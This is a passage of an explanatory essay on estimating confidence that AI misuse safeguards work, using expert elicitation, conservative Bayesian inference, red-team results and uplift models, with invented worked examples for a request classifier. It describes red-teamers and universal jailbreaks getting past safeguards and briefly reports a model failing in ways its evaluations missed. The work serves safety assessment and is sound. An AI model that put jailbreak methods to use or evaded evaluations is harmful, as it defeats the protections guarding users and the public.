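Experts who can't claim faultlessness can still claim a very low pfd, and sometimes they will be wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, mention the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as cases where thorough and costly safety processes gave badly mistaken answers. They ask what risk a passenger accepts on one of the first flights of a new type of aircraft. If the claimed pfd is q_L, the confidence in the claim is θ, and q_H is the worst the pfd could be if the claim is wrong, then the expected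 pfd is at most

θ × q_L + (1 − θ) × q_H

This is the bound for a system that has never run, with q_H replacing 1 as the worst case. With a claimed pfd of 10⁻⁹, 99% confidence and a q_H of 10⁻³, the bound is about 10⁻⁵, ten thousand times the claimed pfd. Almost all of it comes from the 1% chance that the claim is wrong. As before, claiming a lower pfd would hardly reduce the bound, but halving the chance that the claim is wrong would halve it.

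*Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (Strigini, 2025) gives another example. If 90% of newly certified airliner models have an accident rate of at most 10⁻⁷ per flight and the other 10% have a rate of 10⁻², the chance of an accident on a flight in a new model is about 10⁻³. These rates are illustrative, not measured, but they show why a regulator should want to know how often claims of very low accident rates turn out to be wrong.

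Operating without accidents gradually lowers the bound. Bishop and colleagues calculate that an assessor who is 80% confident in a pfd of 10⁻⁵ needs about a thousand demands without an accident before the expected pfd falls to 10⁻⁴. Because the early demands carry most of the risk, the researchers also look for ways to reduce it before operation starts.

Their main proposal is to add fallback claims, which are weaker claims that should hold even if the main one is wrong. Suppose engineers are 90% confident that a classifier's pfd is at most 0.0001. With no other information, the bound on the expected pfd is about 0.1. If they are also 95% confident that the pfd would be at most 0.01 even if the main claim were wrong, the bound falls to 0.006. Most of that 0.006 comes from the 0.5% chance that both claims are wrong. Strigini notes that safety cases often already contain evidence for fallback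 claims, which would be superfluous if the main claim were certain.

Strigini and his colleagues also propose collecting data on how often, and how badly, safety claims have been wrong. They plan to analyse airworthiness directives, the orders aviation regulators issue when they find a dangerous flaw in an aircraft already in service. A similar dataset for AI would record the failure rate claimed for each safeguard before release and what people later discovered about it. Experts could then use these records, instead of their opinion of the current system, as a starting point for θ.

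### Experts on AI risk

AI researchers have begun to try formal elicitation. In a pilot described in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray and colleagues (2025) asked experts to use results from Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, to estimate probabilities for a risk assessment. The benchmark measures what a model can do, and the experts have to judge what that means for actual harm. Murray and colleagues considered the method promising but thought it needed improvement.

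There is better evidence on how forecasts of AI progress have turned out. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, specialists gave an 8.6% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records on other questions, gave it 2.3%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. This one result is weak evidence that the specialists' forecasts were poor, since events with an 8.6% chance do happen. But in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research…* (2026), the institute concluded from recent benchmark results that its median expert was still substantially underestimating progress.

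Experts who expect AI to improve slowly may also underestimate attackers who use it, and so choose too high a confidence θ for an AI safeguard. The superforecasters' good record on other questions didn't give them an advantage on this one, which is a reason for caution about scoring methods like Cooke's.

### Should such probabilities affect safety decisions?

Critics can argue that numbers this unreliable have no place in a safety decision, and *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) partly supports them. It examines a method that breaks an argument for an AI system's safety into smaller claims, asks for a probability for each one, and adds up the doubts. Twenty claims with 95% confidence each have a total doubt of 100%, which leaves no confidence in the conclusion. Multiplying the probabilities, as if the claims were independent, would leave 36%. Under either rule, every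 extra uncertain claim lowers the result, so a thorough safety case tends to look worse than a careless one. The paper warns that the final number may not reliably indicate safety.

The problem is partly in the arithmetic, since claims can be correlated and some can fail without invalidating the conclusion. The inputs are also weak, and precise-looking results can make people forget this. A developer who knows which θ is needed for approval also has a reason to find experts who will supply it.

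But a decision to release a system depends on such a probability even if nobody writes it down. Suppose a regulator will accept an expected pfd of 0.001, and everyone agrees that the classifier's pfd is at most 0.01 even if the developer's claim of 0.0001 is wrong. Approving the classifier before it has any record then makes sense only if θ is at least 91%. If nobody states that number, the decision still depends on it, but nobody can check it. Bishop and colleagues suggest that people are reluctant to state it because, although they accept that a safe system has a small chance of an accident, they are uneasy about admitting that the chance itself is uncertain.

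The reply is convincing up to a point, but an expert's 91% may still be inaccurate, and relying on a bad estimate can be worse than honestly refusing approval. In its guidance on nuclear waste disposal, the NRC sensibly envisions expert judgement complementing data, analysis and experiments.

The regulator can compare the 91% with the range of values the panel defends. If every expert is above 93%, their exact numbers don't matter. If their values range from 60% to 95%, the panel hasn't settled the question, and averaging won't settle it. But the regulator doesn't have to decide who is right, because even for the expert at 60%, about 220 independent demands without a failure would bring the worst-case expected pfd down to 0.001.

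## Combining the three for an AI safeguard

A developer deciding whether to release a model usually has an operational log, red-team results and expert opinions. It can present them in a safety case, a documented argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts the evidence in such arguments into seven overlapping families, with expert opinion and operational data in separate ones. Sorting helps a developer notice what is missing, but the developer still has to decide how much each piece should change the conclusion.

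### From red-team results to expected harm

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents one detailed proposal. A hypothetical developer has to show that an AI assistant adds no more than a set amount of expected harm a year through one route, such as helping people write computer viruses. The potential misusers are novices with little relevant experience and less than $30,000.

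The developer first measures how much time its safeguards add for a misuser. Specialists write a set of harmful requests that covers the route, and paid red-teamers try to get the assistant to answer them. The developer grades each answer against what the assistant would have said without safeguards. This gives a curve for each red-teamer, showing how many requests they got answered within a given number of hours.

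Constant account bans would interrupt the testers' search for weaknesses, so the developer leaves their accounts open. It tells them when they would have lost an account and adds the time a second red team needed to get past the identity checks and open a new one.

An uplift model then converts time into harm:

expected harm per year = attempts per year × damage per success × average chance that an attempt succeeds

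The developer calculates this for a world without the assistant and one with the safeguarded assistant. The difference is the uplift, the harm the assistant adds.

This example uses invented numbers to show where the red-team result enters the calculation. Suppose novices make five attempts a year, each attempt takes 60 days, and each success causes $100 million of damage. Without the assistant, 1% of attempts succeed, so the expected harm is $5 million a year. With an unguarded assistant, 10% would succeed, raising the expected harm to $50 million a year. The red team finds that getting past the safeguards takes 40 of the 60 days, which leaves 20 days of assisted work and a 2% chance of success. The expected harm is then $10 million a year, so the uplift over having no assistant is $5 million a year.

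Only the 40 days came from the red team. Experts estimated the number of attempts, the time people spend on them, the damage and the 1%. They also estimated the 10% and the 2%, using tests of the model's abilities. If there are ten times as many attempts as the experts estimated, the uplift is $50 million, however careful the red team was. Experts also have to judge whether the requests represent the route properly, whether the assistant could cause harm in some other way, and how much time criminals could save with methods that red-teamers can't legally try.

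Clymer and colleagues want the experts to make conservative estimates. As with priors, which estimate is conservative depends on the question. If an expert cautiously raises the estimated chance of success without the assistant from 1% to 1.8%, the estimated uplift falls from $5 million to $1 million, because the assistant now seems to add less. They describe their model as a toy with highly uncertain parameters and accept that some of its assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can make all of them conservative.

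The developer can also use the model to plan for a sudden failure. In one simulation, somebody finds a universal jailbreak after release, and the risk takes three months to cross the acceptable threshold. A developer that can fix its safeguards or restrict access within a month would therefore act in time. This wouldn't help with harms that take only a few days to carry out. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents the approach as one of several options. A developer could also argue that its model lacks the dangerous ability, or help strengthen society's defences.

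The uplift model estimates expected harm, while CBI gives the confidence that a pfd is below a bound. A developer could use the uplift model to choose that bound. If each attempt takes five minutes and independently succeeds with probability 0.01, an attacker needs 100 attempts on average, or about eight hours, for each answer. A developer that needs its safeguards to delay attackers for longer has to set a stricter bound.

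### Confidence in the whole argument

A safety case may contain dozens of claims, and a pfd bound is only one of them. Assurance 2.0, a method by Bloomfield and John Rushby, deals with the whole argument. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* applies it to the claim that a model poses no unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. Reviewers first check the logic and look for reasons to doubt each step. They assign probabilities to the claims only after resolving these doubts or accepting them as remaining risks.

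One part of the argument is that the developer would take the model offline within seven days of a new kind of AI-enabled attack. The developer would have to detect the attack within one day, revise the safety case within five and switch the model off within one more. These three steps, and the assumptions that connect them to their evidence and to the conclusion, make up seven components. To be 95% confident in this part of the argument, the assessor needs about 99.3% confidence in each component, whether they add up the doubts or multiply the probabilities. According to the paper, experts probably could not reach such confidence about future events, and the seven components are a small part of the full safety case.

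The paper also suggests having language models act as the experts in a Delphi exercise, a procedure for collecting and revising expert estimates. Other people could then repeat the exercise and inspect the reasoning, which would make the estimates easier to check but wouldn't by itself make them accurate.

Bloomfield and Rushby recommend that an argument meant to establish a probability for a system should include that probability as a claim and justify it directly. A CBI result such as "the pfd is at most 0.01, with 95% confidence" can be one such claim in the safety case, supported by the evidence for θ. But the 95% depends on the assumptions that demands are independent, that reviewers judged them correctly and that future demands will resemble past ones. If the assessor is 98% sure of each assumption, adding the three 2% doubts to the original 5% reduces the confidence to 89%.

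### Subjective logic

Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, combine evidence with a rival calculus called subjective logic. It represents an opinion about a system as belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. After r successes and s failures,

belief = r/(r + s + W)
disbelief = s/(r + s + W)
uncertainty = W/(r + s + W)

*W* is the weight of the prior, usually 2 for a question with two possible answers. The assessor also chooses a base rate, *a*, the share of the uncertainty that counts in the system's favour. The expected chance of success is the belief plus *a* times the uncertainty.

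With a prior weight W of 2 and a base rate a of 0.5, subjective logic gives the same expected pfd as updating a uniform prior. A classifier that blocks all 300 of 300 dangerous requests gets a belief of 0.993 and an uncertainty of 0.007, so its expected pfd is 0.0033. After n requests with no failures, the expected pfd is always (1 − a)W/(n + W). Raising a from 0.1 to 0.9 reduces it from 0.0060 to 0.0007 on the same record. Subjective logic shows how much uncertainty remains, but the assessor still has to justify a and W, and unlike CBI, it doesn't search for the worst prior.

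The main strength of CUBICS is that it keeps a separate opinion for each situation. Herd and colleagues tested an object detector on a set of driving images. It found about 65% of the people in them, both overall and in clear daylight. The overall figure hid a problem in fog at dawn or dusk, where the detector found only 5 out of 22 people. CUBICS gave this situation an expected success rate of 25% and an uncertainty of 0.083, compared with an uncertainty of 0.0001 for all the images together.

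In the experiment, the prior also affected some conditions more than others. Changing a from 0.1 to 0.9 left the clear-day figure at 65%, because the detector had 4,242 observations for clear days. The same change raised the figure for fog at dawn or dusk from 22% to 28%.

When the situation is uncertain, CUBICS divides each observation among the possibilities. If there is an 80% chance that it was raining, a failure counts as 0.8 of a failure in the record for rain and 0.2 in the record for dry weather. The method depends on roughly correct estimates of the weather. When the researchers deliberately labelled clear-day images as foggy, the detector seemed to improve in fog. Similarly, a request classifier would look better against skilled attackers if reviewers mistook easy requests for skilled attacks.

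### What developers have said about their evidence

In 2024, Anthropic wrote that a safety case should ideally support a bound on the probability of catastrophe from training or deploying an AI system. Somebody has to decide how much evidence is enough to support that bound.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives a recent example of why this is hard. During limited internal use, a model trained to work on long tasks failed in new ways that the company's existing evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from these failures and improved its monitoring before restoring limited access. An assessor using CBI would have faced the same problem, because a θ based on the old evaluations would have covered only the kinds of failure they could detect.

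Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was delaying its largest planned reinforcement learning run. The company said it wanted to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding", but the quoted statement doesn't specify how much evidence would be enough. A rule based on CBI would specify the number of tests, the number of failures allowed and the bound the results must support.

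### A worked example: ordinary misuse

In this invented example, a developer wants to be 95% confident that its classifier misses at most 1 in 100 dangerous requests, so the required bound p is 0.01. The engineers' target ε was 0.001. Some dangerous requests are ordinary misuse, from people who just ask for what they want, and others come from skilled attackers who try to get past the classifier. The developer assesses the two classes separately.

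For ordinary misuse, it has a log of 300 requests. Reviewers have confirmed that each request was dangerous and that the classifier blocked it. Three experts, who have not seen the log, put their confidence θ in the target at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9.

With no failures, the worst-case prior assigns probability θ to a pfd of 0.001 and the remaining probability to a pfd just above 0.01. The chance of 300 successes is 0.999³⁰⁰ = 0.741 at the first pfd and 0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.049 at the second. The developer multiplies each chance by the prior probability of that pfd, then divides the first result by the sum of the two.

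| θ | Weight at 0.001 | Weight just above 0.01 | Worst-case confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 × 0.741 = 0.0741 | 0.9 × 0.049 = 0.0441 | 0.63 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.741 = 0.3704 | 0.5 × 0.049 = 0.0245 | 0.94 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 × 0.741 = 0.6666 | 0.1 × 0.049 = 0.0049 | 0.99 |

The log multiplies every expert's odds by 15.1, but only the expert who started at 0.9 ends up above 95%. Reaching 95% requires a starting θ of at least 0.56. The classical test requires 299 clean demands for this bound, so the same log just passes it.

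Reviewing more of the log would be easier for the developer than persuading the other two experts to raise their θ. The expert at 0.5 needs 26 more clean demands, and the expert at 0.1 needs 269 more. With 569 clean demands in total, all three would accept the claim. This assumes that reviewers notice every failure. If they noticed only half, the expert at 0.5 would be 79% confident in the claim after 300 demands, instead of 94%.

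### A worked example: skilled attackers

For skilled attackers, the developer has a red-team exercise in which one of 200 attempts succeeded. The developer uses the same bound and target, and takes θ as 0.9. In practice, experts may well have less confidence in a classifier's resistance to skilled attackers, so they should state a separate θ for these attackers.

If the attempts are independent, the likelihood of one success and 199 failed attempts is proportional to x(1 − x)¹⁹⁹. It is highest at x = 1/200, or 0.005, which lies between the target and the bound. By the theorem of Zhao and colleagues, the worst-case prior therefore puts the belief of 0.9 at the floor and the remaining 0.1 just above 0.01.

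With a floor of 0.0001, the calculation is:

| | pfd of 0.0001 | pfd just above 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Prior belief | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Likelihood, x(1 − x)¹⁹⁹ | 0.0000980 | 0.0013533 |
| Belief × likelihood | 0.0000882 | 0.0001353 |
| Share of the total | 0.39 | 0.61 |

The worst-case confidence that the bound holds falls from 90% before the exercise to 39% after it. If all 200 attempts had failed, it would have risen to 98%.

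The result also depends heavily on the floor. With a floor of 10⁻¹⁵, the likelihood at the floor is about 10⁻¹⁵, and the confidence falls to about 7 in a trillion. The next table repeats the calculation for other values. Its last column gives the total number of attempts the expert at 0.9 would need to reach 95% confidence if none of the other attempts succeeded.

| Floor | θ = 0.1 | θ = 0.5 | θ = 0.9 | Attempts needed at θ = 0.9 |
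|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 4% | 25% | 75% | 393 |
| 0.0001 | 1% | 7% | 39% | 539 |
| 0.00001 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 6% | 764 |
| 10⁻¹⁵ | near zero | near zero | near zero | 3,054 |

The developer can't claim the bound for skilled attackers on this evidence, and the experts don't need to agree on a floor to decide that. Even if the floor were as high as the target, the expert at 0.9 would reach only 84%.

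The 200 attempts were probably not independent, because red-teamers learn from refusals and copy methods that work. Suppose ten testers made 20 attempts each. If the developer counts each tester as one demand, it has one failure in ten demands. It would then need a bound and a target for the probability that a tester succeeds at least once.

With the same bound, target, floor and θ, the worst-case confidence is now only 2%. The observed failure rate of 0.1 is above the bound, so the worst-case prior puts the doubt at 0.1, the rate that makes this record most likely. By treating the attempts as independent, the developer had counted the winning tester's 19 failed attempts, and everyone else's repeated attempts, as separate evidence of safety.

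### Why the two records must stay separate

A problem with combining the records into 500 demands with one failure is that the developer could then meet its 95% requirement without testing any more attacks. With θ at 0.9 and a floor of 0.0001, the combined record gives a worst-case confidence of 93%, and another 39 clean demands from ordinary misuse would raise it to 95%.

This calculation assumes that both classes have the same pfd, or that 40% of real demands will come from skilled attackers. The 40% figure depends only on how many log entries the developer reviewed and how many attacks it paid for.

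The developer could try to estimate the real share, but attackers can change it. Suppose the classifier misses 1 in 1,000 ordinary requests and 3 in 100 skilled attacks. In a year with 10,000 ordinary dangerous requests and 200 skilled attacks, its overall pfd is 0.0016. One attacker then writes a script that makes another 5,000 skilled attacks. The overall pfd rises to 0.011 and exceeds the bound, even though the classifier hasn't changed.

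Herd and colleagues weight each situation by how often it occurs, which makes sense for an object detector because drivers can't make fog more common to confuse it. Attackers can change the mix of inputs a classifier sees, so it is safer to require the bound of 0.01 for each class. The bound then holds for any mixture of the two classes.

### Joining the two conclusions

The developer must combine its two results to claim that both bounds hold. With θ at 0.9 and a floor of 0.0001 for both classes, it is 99% confident about ordinary misuse and 39% confident about skilled attackers. Multiplying the two confidences gives 39.2%, and subtracting the sum of the two doubts from 100% gives 38.7%. The second method looks safe because it normally works however the two claims are related.

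It isn't safe here because the developer calculated each confidence from only one of the records, and the classifier's performance against one class may be evidence about its performance against the other. Once the developer knows both records, it has to use both for each claim.

For example, the experts' statements are consistent with believing that the classifier's pfd against skilled attackers is about 0.005 if it is bad at ordinary misuse and 0.0001 if it is good at ordinary misuse. One success in 200 attacks is much more likely in the first case, so the red-team result becomes evidence that the classifier is bad at ordinary misuse. Worst-case confidence in the ordinary bound then falls from 99% to 88%.

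The developer therefore needs an assumption about how the two failure probabilities are related. The table gives the worst-case confidence under three assumptions.

| Assumption | Ordinary bound holds | Attack bound holds | Both hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 31% | 30% |
| The two pfds are independent in the prior | 99% | 39% | 39% |
| The pfd for skilled attackers is at least as high as for ordinary misuse | 93% | 46% | 46% |

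Independence in the prior means that experts who learned one pfd would not change their beliefs about the other. This is hard to defend for a single classifier, because poor training data could weaken it against both classes. The third assumption is more plausible, since skilled attackers can also make ordinary requests. Conveniently, it implies that a classifier that meets the bound for skilled attackers also meets it for ordinary misuse. But the assumption could be wrong if, for instance, the developer had trained the classifier so heavily on clever attacks that it missed plain requests.

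None of these assumptions brings the joint claim close to 95%. With better red-team results, the choice of assumption could have decided whether the developer released the model.

### Counting each piece of evidence once

CBI requires the experts' beliefs from before they saw the evidence. If a developer elicits θ after the experts have seen some results, then updates it on those same results, the results are counted twice.

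In the example, the expert who started at 0.5 reached 94% after 300 clean demands. Suppose somebody asks for the expert's opinion only at this point, records θ as 0.94 and updates it on the same 300 demands. The result is 99.6%, so the developer seems to have met its requirement without any new evidence.

Double counting can also make the result too pessimistic. An engineer who was 90% confident before the red-team exercise might lower this to 39% after hearing about the successful attack. If the developer then updated that 39% on the same exercise, it would fall below 5%.

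The floor can cause the same problem less visibly. Suppose the experts had no view about the floor before the exercise but argue afterwards that a classifier somebody has just broken must have a pfd of at least 0.0001. The attack is then counted twice, as the one failure in the record and as support for the floor, which raises the confidence from almost zero to 39%. A valid floor has to rest on evidence other than that attack.

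The simplest precaution is for the experts to write down and date their θ and floor before the red-team exercise begins. If they have already seen the results, the developer can treat their θ as a belief that takes those results into account, and update it only on later tests by other people. If the red-teamers tested the live system, the developer should also remove their requests from the operational log.

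Changes to the classifier need similar care, because rerunning attacks that engineers have trained it on gives little evidence of how it will handle new ones. In the safety case by Clymer and colleagues, the developer avoids training on the testers' requests, except through the routine patching it would also do in real use. This reduces the risk that the safeguard becomes good only at stopping the people who tested it.

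### What a developer should report

The developer should publish enough for somebody else to repeat the calculation with different beliefs. For the invented classifier, the report could look like this:

| What to report | In the example |
|---|---|
| Definition of a demand | One dangerous request, with ordinary misuse and skilled attacks in separate records. The report says who judged each outcome and what counted as a failure. |
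| Source of each number | The bound of 0.01 comes from a model of harm and the target of 0.001 from the design requirements. The report gives the evidence for θ and the floor, and the date on which the experts stated them. |
| Results for a range of beliefs | Ordinary misuse: 63%, 94% and 99% for θ of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. Skilled attackers at θ of 0.9: from almost zero to 75%, depending on the floor. |
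| Contribution of the prior to the log-odds | Ordinary misuse at θ of 0.9: 3.2 doublings from the prior and 3.9 from the log, so 45% comes from the prior. |
| Record that would change the decision | Ordinary misuse at θ of 0.9: a failure on the next demand would cut the confidence from 99% to 64%. Skilled attackers: another 339 attempts without a success would raise it from 39% to 95%. Both figures use a floor of 0.0001. |

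A percentage is not a meaningful measure of the prior's contribution when the prior and the record have opposite effects. For skilled attackers, the prior adds 3.2 doublings and the red-team record subtracts 3.8, so the developer should report the two numbers separately.

The 339 further attempts would have to test the same version of the classifier, with the weakness left unfixed. The developer should also decide before testing which results would lead it to release the model, restrict access or keep working on the classifier, so that it can't choose a θ, a floor and a way of counting attempts to suit the results.
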